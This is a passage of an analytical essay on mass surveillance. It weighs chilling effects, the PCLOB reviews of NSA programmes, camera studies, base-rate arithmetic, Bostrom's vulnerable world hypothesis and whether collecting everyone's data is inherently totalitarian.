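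Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed people with more to fear, in Uganda and Zimbabwe, for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024). They found that surveillance discouraged people from speaking freely and weakened the trust they needed to organise. Interviews cannot show how common these effects are, but they do show why a national average can mislead. A 5% fall in searches could mean that everyone held back slightly or that a small group stopped altogether. If that group includes journalists and opposition organisers, everyone else loses the benefit of their work.

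Taken together, the studies of actual behaviour suggest that lawful reading and searching on sensitive subjects fell by between 2% and 10%, with no good evidence that the drop lasted for years. Most people kept reading, but they were responding to a government that most Americans did not expect to punish them for looking something up.

### The US Army's files on civilians

Democracies have also used surveillance against lawful political activity. In the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a domestic intelligence programme with about 1,500 plain-clothes agents and compiled files on at least 100,000 Americans.

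After President Lyndon Johnson sent troops to Detroit during a deadly riot in the summer of 1967, commanders wanted to know more about the cities where they might have to deploy next. The programme grew out of that need, which would have justified collecting street maps and the names of local officials. Instead, agents went to peaceful protests and wrote down who was there. Some joined political groups under false identities, and at the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, agents posed as a television news crew to film interviews with demonstrators. Reports went to Fort Holabird in Baltimore, where the Army kept some of the information on a computer. The Army's files also covered elected politicians, including Adlai Stevenson III, who later became a senator for Illinois.

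Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, revealed in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970 that the Army was watching civilians. Other former agents came forward, and in 1971 Senator Sam Ervin held public hearings. The Army began to shut the programme down, and the Defense Department restricted military surveillance of civilians.

People the Army had watched also sued, arguing that the programme discouraged them from speaking and organising. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four, ruling that such discouragement was not enough without some specific harm or threat of it. William Rehnquist, who had defended the administration's position at Ervin's hearings, voted with the majority. The press and the Senate had stopped the programme, but the decision made it hard for later targets of surveillance to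 sue, because people rarely know enough about a secret file to show what harm it has done them.

### Many democracies watch and remain free

The strongest reply is that large surveillance systems are common in democracies, and most of those countries are still free. Britain intercepts communications in bulk, yet its newspapers attack ministers daily and its voters removed the government in 2024. China's police bought facial recognition for a party already determined to suppress protest, and the Stasi served a dictatorship. On this view, the harm comes from the government using the tools, and an accountable government can use them safely.

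The reply is right that surveillance capacity alone does not turn a democracy into a dictatorship, and the studies above do not show otherwise. Beraja and colleagues studied one authoritarian country, and nobody has shown that buying cameras makes a free country less democratic.

But abuses in democracies also come from weak safeguards, not just from a few bad officials. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, number-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. They found that many of the same features enabled repression in both democracies and autocracies, including weak rules against misuse and human overseers who did not do their job. They had expected these features to differ greatly between types of government. The comparison shows that a democratic constitution does not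 by itself supply working safeguards, although a sample of six controversial systems cannot show how often democratic surveillance goes wrong.

A country can also remain free while some people in it do not fully benefit from that freedom. Barez and colleagues point to London, where police used live facial recognition at protests. Judges examined the practice only months later, when anyone who had been too afraid to attend had already missed the protest.

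Democracies have stayed free partly because people found out about abuses and stopped them. The Army's programme ended after a former officer disclosed it, and later scandals, such as the FBI's misuse of foreign intelligence databases, led to new restrictions. This record is better evidence that accountability works, at least when enough people know what is going on, than that surveillance is harmless. Automation could weaken that accountability by reducing the number of people in a position to object, from 1,500 in a programme that needs 1,500 agents to perhaps a few dozen.

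### What would change if no human read the data

Almost all of this evidence comes from systems in which people read at least some of the results. Some of the harm would probably disappear if no person read them. Lichter and colleagues note that their estimates include the effect of using informers inside social networks. A machine that reads messages does not require anyone to betray a friend, so neighbours might trust each other more under AI surveillance than they did under the Stasi. Bored or malicious officials also could not pass around embarrassing details that they never saw.

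Replacing human readers with machines would suppress protest almost as much if the machine's output still led to arrests, since China already uses facial-recognition software to watch people. In Xinjiang, the change might even make things worse, because it would remove the officer who could decide that a call from a sister was harmless.

Chilling effects are the hardest case to predict. The people who avoided Wikipedia's terrorism articles in 2013 probably worried less that an NSA analyst was watching them read than that a computer would record the visit and somebody might use the record later. A promise that no human reads the data would not remove that worry unless people also believed that the computer would delete the data and that nothing would happen to them because of it. None of these studies tested how people behave under such a promise.

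## Does mass data collection make people safer?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, has examined how much two American surveillance programmes help stop terrorist attacks. Its five members, who had access to classified files, found almost no benefit from one programme and a real benefit from the other.

### The phone-records programme and Section 702

Under the phone-records programme that Snowden exposed in June 2013, certain American phone companies gave the NSA daily records of the metadata, but not the content, of nearly every call. The agency kept these records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to agree that there was reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one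 step further out. If each phone had contact with 100 others and none overlapped, a single search would return about a million numbers.

The Board's chairman, David Medine, told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that the programme had shown only minimal value against terrorism. The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

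The records did help in two modest ways. They gave investigators extra leads on the contacts of known suspects, although the FBI mostly gathered the same information itself. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection, so investigators could spend their time elsewhere. A review group advising President Obama had reached a similar conclusion in December 2013, adding that investigators could readily have obtained the useful records in time with conventional court orders.

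The agencies cooperated fully with the Board and had every reason to offer their best examples, so their failure to identify a single success from seven years of the programme counts heavily against it. This does not prove that the programme could never have had one, because large attacks are rare and a government might wait decades for the case that justified the effort.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, instead lets the government collect the communications of chosen foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. The government also obtains the messages of Americans who are in touch with those foreigners, which is known as incidental collection. The Washington Times (2023) reported that all five members of the Board agreed that the programme was valuable, but that they had serious questions about its effect on Americans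 and two refused to sign the final report. The Board concluded that the United States is safer with the programme than without it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Report on Section 702*.

Targeting probably explains part of the difference, because under Section 702 the NSA starts with particular people it has a reason to watch, though they need not be suspected criminals. But the programmes differed in other ways. Section 702 gives analysts the content of messages, and it covers foreigners abroad, whom the FBI would struggle to investigate by ordinary means.

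The evidence for Section 702 also looks weakest where the FBI has other ways to investigate. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name. But the Board wrote, in a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, that the FBI had struggled to show the unique value of these searches in criminal investigations. Surveillance therefore seems most useful when investigators already have a likely target and no easier way to learn about them.

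The benefit of either programme is hard to quantify. In 2014 the Board asked the intelligence agencies to develop a method for assessing whether their counterterrorism programmes worked. Six months later, The Intercept (2015) reported that they had not done so.

### Cameras and crime

Researchers know more about how cameras affect ordinary crime, because it is common enough to count. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* summarises a 2019 review by Piza, Welsh and colleagues, which pooled 76 studies. Each study compared crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area that got them and in a similar area that did not. Overall, cameras were associated with a modest but statistically significant fall in crime. The fall was largest and most consistent in car parks, and crime also fell in residential areas. Only 6 of 50 studies found that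 crime moved elsewhere, while 15 found signs that nearby areas benefited too.

In an earlier review of 44 studies, from 2009, crime fell by 16% overall and by 51% in car parks, but the effects in other settings were small and not statistically significant.

The car-park result is less certain than it looks. A 2017 review by Alexandrie used only randomised and natural experiments, which better separate the effect of cameras from other changes in an area. It found that crime fell by 24 to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations but did not fall in parking facilities. The review covered only seven studies, so the safest conclusion is that cameras reduce some crime in some places.

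The 2019 review also found that cameras reduced crime when somebody actively monitored them, but not when they only recorded. This is indirect evidence for AI surveillance, because software could watch the cameras that nobody watches now. But the software would need to get a police officer or guard to the scene in time, as a human operator can.

It is much less clear that any of this applies to terrorism. A thief who sees a camera can decide that a car radio is not worth the risk of arrest. Some terrorists expect to die in the attack, and they can plan it in places with no cameras. Terrorists are also very rare, which makes them hard to find even with an excellent detector.

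### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait being searched for. Suppose 300 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks, a base rate of one in a million. The government screens everyone with a detector that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector flags 297 of the 300 plotters. It also flags 0.1% of the other 299,999,700 people, or about 300,000. Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is a plotter, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of people correctly.

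In general, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of plotters the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is:

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When plotters are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, the share of flagged people who are plotters depends almost entirely on how the false-alarm rate, *f*, compares with the base rate, *b*. For half of the flagged people to be plotters, *f* has to be about as low as *b*.

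| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms | Plotters flagged | Flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 297 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 297 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 297 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 300 | 297 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 | 297 | 99% |

If police spent 40 hours on each person the original detector flagged, they would need 12 million hours, or a year's work from about 6,700 investigators. A detector with one false alarm per million people would flag 597 people, about half of them plotters, and a national police force could easily check them all.

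These figures assume that the government screens everybody once. If it screened them every day and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% each time, there would be 300,000 false alarms a day. If the errors were random, the detector would flag about 92 million innocent people at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag the same people repeatedly, such as chemistry teachers and crime novelists.

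The result also depends on the number of plotters, which nobody knows in advance. If there were 30, the detector with one false alarm per million would still flag 300 innocent people, and only 9% of the people on its list would be plotters.

The same arithmetic helps explain why targeted surveillance can work better. Suppose investigators use the original detector, with its 0.1% error rate, on just 100,000 people who have been in contact with known terrorists, and 100 of those people are plotters. It would flag 99 plotters and about 100 innocent people. The results are better because plotters are a thousand times more common in this group than in the whole population.

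### Screening in stages and testing the detector

A government that insisted on screening everyone could do it in stages. If it gave the 300,297 flagged people a second test as accurate as the first, that test would flag 294 plotters and about 300 innocent people. Together, the two tests would be almost as good as a detector with one false alarm per million, but they would miss three more plotters.

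Staged screening works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A novelist researching a bomb plot may look suspicious to software that reads web searches and, for the same reason, to software that reads emails. The second test therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as bank records or an interview. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the roughly 300,000 innocent people who failed the first, about 30,000 would remain on the list. Staged screening spares most of the population a close inspection, but those 300,000 people would still undergo one.

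A very capable AI might need fewer stages. It could read the novelist's searches alongside the emails to the publisher and recognize that the novelist was not a threat. For half the people on its list to be real threats after a single stage, it could flag no more than about one innocent person in a million in total, however many times it checked each person.

Such a system is mathematically possible, but it would be very hard to know that a government had one. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below one in a million, testers would have to run the system on about three million innocent people with no false alarms. They could find enough people, because almost everyone is innocent. But if the system flagged someone, they would have to work out whether it had made a mistake or found a plotter who had not yet acted.

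The share of plotters it catches is even harder to test. To be 95% confident that the system catches at least 99% of them, testers would have to see it catch about 300 real plotters without missing any, and in the example that is every plotter in the country. They could use people convicted of past plots, but the police caught those people by older methods, so the most careful plotters would be missing. Future plotters would also learn to avoid whatever gave the earlier ones away. Volunteers could act out plots, but a system that catches volunteers might still miss someone who has spent a year hiding from it.

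The task is easier if the AI looks for preparations instead of intentions. Someone building a bomb has to do particular things with particular materials, whereas an angry message may lead to nothing. The best-known argument for watching everyone involves a hypothetical system that looks for such preparations.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), bases his argument on disasters far larger than any terrorist attack so far, and by the paper's standards even the attacks of September 11, 2001 were insignificantly small. The failure of the phone-records programme therefore does not refute his argument, though the difficulty of finding rare people still applies to it.

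Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban physics research, but somebody else would make the discovery or leak it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide them. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened.

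The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems. People also have many different motives, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

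Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, and the threat of prison would not deter them. If destroying a city became easy, police would have to stop practically all of them beforehand. Bostrom argues that states would then need to monitor everyone closely enough to notice the preparations.

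The paper describes a system that could do this, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the video and may ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or police unit. People can take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

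Bostrom calculates that monitoring everybody on Earth would take less than 1% of the world's economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. That price is hypothetical. At the prices used earlier for East Germany, having a language model read 10,000 words a day costs about $6 per person a year, but continuous video contains far more data.

The Panopticon would partly avoid the base-rate problem because a false alarm would lead to a quick check instead of a 40-hour investigation. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 8 billion wearers each day, it would raise 8 million false alarms. At five minutes each, about 83,000 officers could review them all. But those officers would look in on 8 million innocent people every day, many of them at home.

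Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the checking. The system would send an anonymised video to 100 randomly chosen people, and the authorities would receive the original only if at least 10 of them voted to investigate. This would make it harder for an official to spy on a personal enemy, but it might not remove many false alarms. If each viewer independently had a 5% chance of wrongly voting to investigate, about 3% of innocent videos would go to the authorities, and if the chance were 10%, more than half would.

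A frightened public might tolerate many more mistakes. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, there would be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of people would fail even that standard, because it flags about a thousand innocent people for every plotter.

### Bostrom's own warnings

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The paper presents the danger as one reason for stronger surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations that it mostly leaves aside. It does not conclude that governments should build the Panopticon.

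"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" acknowledges that despotic governments could use better surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to suppress unpopular beliefs and ways of life. Constant recording might also have a chilling effect. Bostrom gave the "freedom tag" its Orwellian name as a reminder of how else a government could use the device. His argument supports only the power to stop acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, but a government with the Panopticon could stop many others.

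A government could wait until a black ball appears before building the system, but Bostrom replies that construction would take many years, while the warning might come only days or hours ahead. The government could instead build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. The paper quotes a similar warning about compulsory cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey that rule for years, but a successor could still use the cameras without a warrant.

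### Would other defences work better?

Very few people want to kill millions, and those who do may lack the skill or organisation to do it. Terrorists with a political goal may also have reason to avoid destruction on that scale, since it could ruin their cause. Bostrom answers that a tiny fraction of humanity would be enough if killing millions were easy. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both showed such a motive when they tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

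Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of such people would help surprisingly little. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to use a new weapon, and the number of users needed to devastate civilisation is unknown but lies between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Persuading half of the 10,000 to give up would prevent the disaster only if it took more than 5,000 users. The chance of that is about 7.5%, because the doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 covers roughly 30% of a tenfold range and there are four such ranges. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10%. The argument is sound if the uncertainty is that wide, but a weapon that needed thousands of users would be a very different case from one that needed a single user.

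Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that surveillance could increase the number of people who would destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation, so even well-intentioned surveillance might create new enemies. The idea is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how often such radicalisation happens. By Bostrom's arithmetic, even doubling the number of these people might increase the risk only modestly.

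A more serious objection is that surveillance could lead to totalitarianism, which could be as great a danger as the one surveillance is meant to prevent. A civilisation might recover from losing 15% of its people, but a tyranny that could detect every conspiracy might last indefinitely, and if it ruled the whole world, nobody outside could help remove it. Bostrom accepts that this could happen and suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system can operate. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

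The paper doesn't estimate either risk, though, so it cannot show that the trade would be worthwhile. The Panopticon also does little about dangers from governments themselves, such as a weapon that favours whichever state strikes first. Bostrom notes that states' stronger control over their own populations may even have helped them fight bloodier wars.

Controls on dangerous materials and equipment would involve watching far fewer people than mass data collection does. Bostrom recommends starting with several of these controls, including background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of DNA-making machines being sold to anyone. These controls also help with the base-rate problem, because far fewer people handle a dangerous virus than own a phone. Bostrom objects that they work only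 for some technologies, since no government could control access to a weapon made from glass, metal and batteries.

Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that they can identify those that could destroy civilisation and avoid developing them. He compares this to taking a car to a mechanic, who knows which parts tend to fail and does not need to monitor all of them. Mapping would help governments decide which materials to control without requiring them to watch the public. But inventions are hard to predict, and a detailed map of ways to destroy civilisation would help the people it was meant to stop. Bostrom makes the general point that assessing a risk can itself create dangerous information.

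Defences may also improve along with weapons. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slowing technology down could delay the discovery of an antidote. If a new virus threatened billions of people, cheap vaccines and protective equipment might stop it without anyone monitoring the population. Bostrom also wants protective technologies, such as air filtration and outbreak monitoring, to arrive before the dangers they protect against. But he warns that attackers may always have the advantage with some weapons, possibly including nuclear weapons. An attacker may also need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach almost everyone in time.

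No one knows whether people could invent a weapon that is easy to make, impossible to defend against and built from materials too common to control. The case for monitoring everyone depends on all three conditions. If a threat doesn't meet all of them, governments have less dangerous options, and the American record on mass data collection gives them good reason to try those before collecting everyone's data.

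## Is collecting everyone's data for security inherently totalitarian?

Critics often call mass surveillance totalitarian, and they may mean any of three things: that collecting everyone's data is totalitarian in itself, whoever does it and for whatever reason; that it tends to turn free countries into totalitarian ones; or only that it would make totalitarian rule easier to impose and harder to end. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another.

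### Two theories of totalitarianism

Mussolini used the word "totalitarian" to praise a state that left nothing outside its control. In the 1950s political theorists applied it to Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. Brooker's *Non Democratic Regimes* compares the two classic accounts of totalitarianism.

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt counted only Hitler's and Stalin's regimes as totalitarian, along with the governments that Stalin's movement set up in Eastern Europe. In the chapter *Ideology and Terror*, she distinguished their rule from ordinary tyranny. A tyrant uses terror against opponents, but a totalitarian government continues it after the opposition is gone, because it claims to be carrying out a law of nature or history under which whole races or classes must disappear.

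In Arendt's account, the job of the secret police also changes, from finding people who have committed crimes to standing ready to arrest whichever category of people the leader names next, the "objective enemy". Nothing a member of that category does can clear them. The police also punish crimes that somebody might logically commit. In the Moscow trials, Stalin's officials reasoned that a crisis could topple him and push a new government into an alliance with Hitler, and then accused old Bolsheviks of plotting that.

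Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski applied the term "totalitarian" to more countries in 1956. They defined it by six features that support one another: an official ideology, a single party, a police force that uses terror, a monopoly on communications, a monopoly on weapons and a centrally directed economy.

Neither definition mentions collecting data about everyone. Britain intercepts communications in bulk but has at most one of the six features, the control of weapons. A system that looks for people who are building bombs also differs in a basic way from Arendt's secret police, because it targets people for what they do. Xinjiang is much closer to her description. The woman detained there over calls from her sister abroad had done nothing herself to fall into a category treated as dangerous.

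Both theories still give surveillance a role. Arendt describes a filing system reportedly invented by the Okhrana, the tsar's secret police. Each suspect had a large card with their name in a red circle at the centre, surrounded by political friends in smaller red circles, other acquaintances in green and friends of friends in brown. Lines joined those who knew each other. Only the size of the card limited the method. Arendt thought the totalitarian police dreamed of a single map of the whole population, showing who was connected to whom and how closely, which she considered difficult but not impossible to make. A national database of phone records comes close to such a map.

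Friedrich and Brzezinski noticed that even totalitarian regimes left "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where people could keep their distance from official enthusiasm. Software that read everybody's messages could extend surveillance into those places.

Scholars have complained since the 1960s that people use the word "totalitarian" too loosely. Redefining it to cover any state that watches everybody would make it looser still, putting modern Britain in the same category as Stalin's Russia. A more useful question is whether collecting everyone's data damages freedom even under a government nothing like Stalin's.

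### Power that nobody uses

Republican theorists of liberty, who take their name from the Roman republic and not from the American party, think that it can. Theirs is the view that freedom means non-domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains domination by starting with a single choice among options that are up to the person choosing. Suppose a teacher can go to an opposition meeting, write to a newspaper or stay at home. Applied to surveillance, the argument runs like this:

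1. She is free in this choice only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with it.
2. An official who knows enough about her has power to interfere. He could threaten to reveal an affair, or dig out an old mistake on a tax form.
3. A state that collects everyone's data knows enough about everyone.
4. If officials may use that knowledge as they please, their power is unchecked.
5. Everyone in the database is therefore less free, even if no official ever opens a file.

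The historian Quentin Skinner, in an interview with Richard Marshall, traces the idea to Roman law, which defined a slave as someone in the power of a master. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Skinner uses this point to answer William Hague, the British minister who told Parliament after the Snowden disclosures that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear. Skinner argues that people under surveillance depend on somebody else's decision to leave them alone.

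*A republican account of the value of privacy* (Roberts, 2015) separates three situations. An official might read the teacher's messages and get her dismissed, read them and do nothing although she finds out, or read them and do nothing without her ever knowing. Every theory of liberty can object to the dismissal. A liberal who defines freedom as non-interference can also object if she finds out and starts to censor herself. Only a republican says that she has lost any freedom in the third situation, which is the situation of most people monitored by a well-run secret programme.

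Horňanová (2024), in *How to be free when the state is watching*, goes further and argues that a state can dominate citizens by having the capacity for mass surveillance, even before using it. Taken literally, this claim is too broad, because it implies that any government that could afford the $100 million a year estimated earlier already dominates its people, whatever its laws.

Liberals reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. *Being Free, Feeling Free* records their objection that the mere possibility of interference should not count as a loss of freedom. A stranger on a railway platform could push you in front of a train, but hardly anybody thinks this makes you unfree. Every state has police and soldiers who could lock up anyone. If unused power destroyed freedom, no citizen of any state would ever have been free, and a database would add little to the problem.

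Republicans answer that the probability of interference can be low for a bad reason. The teacher can lower it by flattering the official and dropping her opposition friends. If only the probability mattered, grovelling would make her freer. *Rawls and Non-Domination* describes such servility as the telltale sign that somebody is subject to arbitrary power, and adds that republicans want to remove arbitrary power, not all power. The threat of a murder charge checks the stranger on the platform, and courts check the police. On this view, the important question about a database is who can stop its owner from misusing it. The present officials' good intentions are not enough, because those officials may change their minds or lose the next election.

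The republicans seem to have the stronger argument. Their theory explains why a secret file on a judge is alarming even before anyone uses it. But they can't demand a complete absence of domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any one of its members. If that is right, republicans can only compare systems by how much unchecked power each leaves and over whom. A surveillance system under firm majority control might be safe for most citizens but still let them dominate an unpopular minority.

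The checks would have to cover companies too. Hoye and Monaghan, whose work John Danaher discusses for IEET, argue that the usual accounts of surveillance and freedom focus too much on the state.

A successful argument about domination would show that unchecked mass collection takes away freedom on its own. That is a serious charge, but it would not show that mass collection is totalitarian, because slave-owners and absolute kings dominated people long before totalitarian rule existed.

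### Censuses, tax records and medical registers

Democracies already collect a lot of data about everyone. A census covers every household, the tax office knows most people's incomes, and many countries register every case of cancer. Few people think this makes a country unfree, so collecting everyone's data cannot be the whole problem. According to *Privacy in the republic*, republicans have traditionally worried that people would use a right to privacy to escape their duties as citizens. That worry gives republicans their own reason to accept some data collection.

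A census has a short list of questions that anyone can read beforehand, and people know what they answered. It doesn't track their movements or record whom they talk to, and officials mostly want totals. Tax records are a harder case because they are compulsory, concern named individuals and can be used to send people to prison. But tax law sets out in advance what the state will look at and what it will punish, and a taxpayer can appeal. Secret surveillance of messages covers anything a person might say, and its targets rarely learn enough to complain.

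In Boston Review, the legal scholar William Simon cites bioethicists led by Ruth Faden who think patients have a duty to let researchers use their anonymised treatment records. On this view, refusing is free riding, because everyone may benefit from the research. A government could make the same argument about security, since everyone benefits when the police prevent a bombing. But unlike medical researchers, the police can arrest the people whose data they collect.

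These differences last only as long as the rules that create them. During the Second World War, Congress lifted the confidentiality of the US census, and the Census Bureau gave other agencies information that helped them find Japanese Americans. In the Netherlands, ordinary population registers that recorded each person's religion helped the German occupiers find Jews to deport.

### Do surveillance systems keep acquiring new purposes?

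Both of those wartime cases are examples of function creep. Critics often treat it as almost inevitable, with good reason. The expensive part of a surveillance system is already in place, so a second use costs little. Officials also tend to compare a proposed use with the last one they approved rather than with the original promise. AI probably makes this worse, because the operator of a language model can watch for something new just by typing a new question, whereas the Stasi needed more staff.

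A list of examples cannot show how strong the tendency is, however, because governments sometimes reverse an expansion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each year that officials widen a system's purpose. If nobody ever narrows it again, the chance that they have widened it is 45% after 30 years and 87% after a century. But if there is also a 4% chance each year that a court or parliament reverses any expansion, the system would spend only about a third of its time in the wider form in the long run. The rate of reversal therefore matters as much as the rate of expansion.

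Evidence against function creep would therefore include systems that kept to their original purpose for decades and systems that governments cut back. The US Army's domestic programme spread from riot planning to peaceful politics before the government shut it down. Schneier on Security's *July 2026 Archives* reports that Denver and other American cities are dropping their Flock number-plate cameras. It adds that switching to another brand, such as Axon, may not reduce the loss of privacy, so this may not be a reversal.

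Scandals are a poor sample of surveillance systems, because newspapers rarely report on a system that has kept to its original purpose, such as a speed camera used only to catch speeding drivers. A fair test would select many systems at launch, record their permitted uses and follow them for decades. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect that purposes will often widen, but not to assume that they always will.

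Moving from wider uses of the data to totalitarianism is a much bigger step. The July 2026 issue of Schneier's *Crypto-Gram* includes an item on the use of Flock cameras for stalking, which is a frightening abuse but does not amount to totalitarianism. Totalitarian regimes have also usually taken power before building their surveillance, as the Nazis, the Bolsheviks and the East German communists did. This counts against the claim that surveillance turns free countries totalitarian, though no free country in the past had surveillance as cheap as today's.

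### Simon and Ben-Shahar on the costs of fear

Simon thinks much of the alarm about surveillance reflects a "paranoid style" that liberals used to criticise in the right. He says slippery-slope arguments would rule out almost any kind of law enforcement, since most police powers invade privacy and officials can abuse them. He would ask instead whether a practice identifies wrongdoers effectively, shares its burdens fairly and keeps officials accountable.

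He argues that broad automated surveillance often meets those standards better than the alternatives do. Witnesses misremember strangers, informers lie and even confessions can be false. A red-light camera detects violations more reliably than a police officer does, and it can be set to record only those, whereas the officer also sees everything else. Stop-and-frisk searches fall heavily on law-abiding Black people, but a system that covers everyone gives the majority a reason to protest if officials abuse it. Cameras can also restrain the state, which is why prisoners' advocates ask for more of them in prisons. People who are afraid of criminals may speak and act more freely if surveillance makes them safer, an effect Simon calls "warming".

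Simon's argument is persuasive for a camera that watches for one offence at one junction, but less so for a language model that reads messages. He assumes that the rules of electronic surveillance are fully specified, so publishing them would show exactly what the system does. But publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model would not let anyone predict whom it will flag. Collecting everyone's data also does not guarantee that suspicion is shared equally. The Xinjiang platform covers the whole region, but the authorities built it to control a Muslim minority. Simon also accepts that intrusions on solitude and intimacy need a very strong justification, so his argument gives little support to listening in people's homes.

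Ben-Shahar, in *Why Fear Data*, complains that privacy law ignores the lives that data could save. His main example is car insurers that record hard braking, sharp acceleration and phone use, then charge safer drivers less. From the published studies, he estimates that this tracking cuts fatal accidents by about 30%. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so he concludes that a tracker in every car would save 12,000 lives annually. He wants to make the trackers compulsory. California forbids insurers to track anything except mileage, even if the driver agrees.

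The estimate may be too high. In one of the studies, total fatal accidents fell by 4.61% when 9% of policyholders joined. If the people who joined account for the whole fall, they must have cut their own fatal accidents by 51%, a remarkable improvement for drivers who Ben-Shahar thinks were probably among the safest to begin with. People who volunteer for a discount may also respond to tracking more than people forced to accept it. But even a third of the effect would save 4,000 lives a year, and opponents of the trackers should have to explain why privacy matters more than saving those lives.

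Tracking works here because drivers know that they are being monitored and that bad driving will cost them money. Critics of surveillance fear the same effect when knowing they are monitored discourages people from going to a protest. An insurer needs to know how hard people brake, not where they are going, so the safety benefit does not justify keeping a record of everyone's journeys. Ben-Shahar's demand that governments count benefits also weakens the case for security programmes that had almost none, such as the American collection of phone records.

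### Turnkey totalitarianism

The fear of turnkey totalitarianism is that a later government need only switch on what an earlier one built. This fear applies even if the builders had good intentions and there was no function creep. William Binney, a former NSA official, warned in 2012 that the United States was very close to being a turnkey totalitarian state.

Time is a large part of the argument. A new dictator is most vulnerable in the first months, while judges, officers and opposition parties can still organise. Building a secret police force from nothing would give them that time, but a ruler who inherited a working surveillance system could look up the likely organisers on the first day.

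The software entrepreneur Maciej Cegłowski made a similar point in his testimony to a US Senate committee, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy* (Idle Words, 2019). The Xinjiang platform sorts people into 36 categories of suspect, and Cegłowski says it uses the same commercial technology that American companies use to get people to click on ads. He describes the tools as working as designed, "except for a different master".

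If the tools are that common, a democracy may gain little by refusing to build the system, because a dictator could buy one in a few months. But no dictator can buy recordings of the past ten years if nobody made them. Without an archive, a new regime has only what people say from then on, when they know to be careful, while an archive would also give it what they said when it was safe to say it. Arendt describes a society in which every word is open to "retrospective" interpretation, and stored conversations would give the interpreters far more words to interpret. The turnkey argument is therefore much stronger against long retention than against owning cameras or software.

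### Could a totalitarian regime become permanent?

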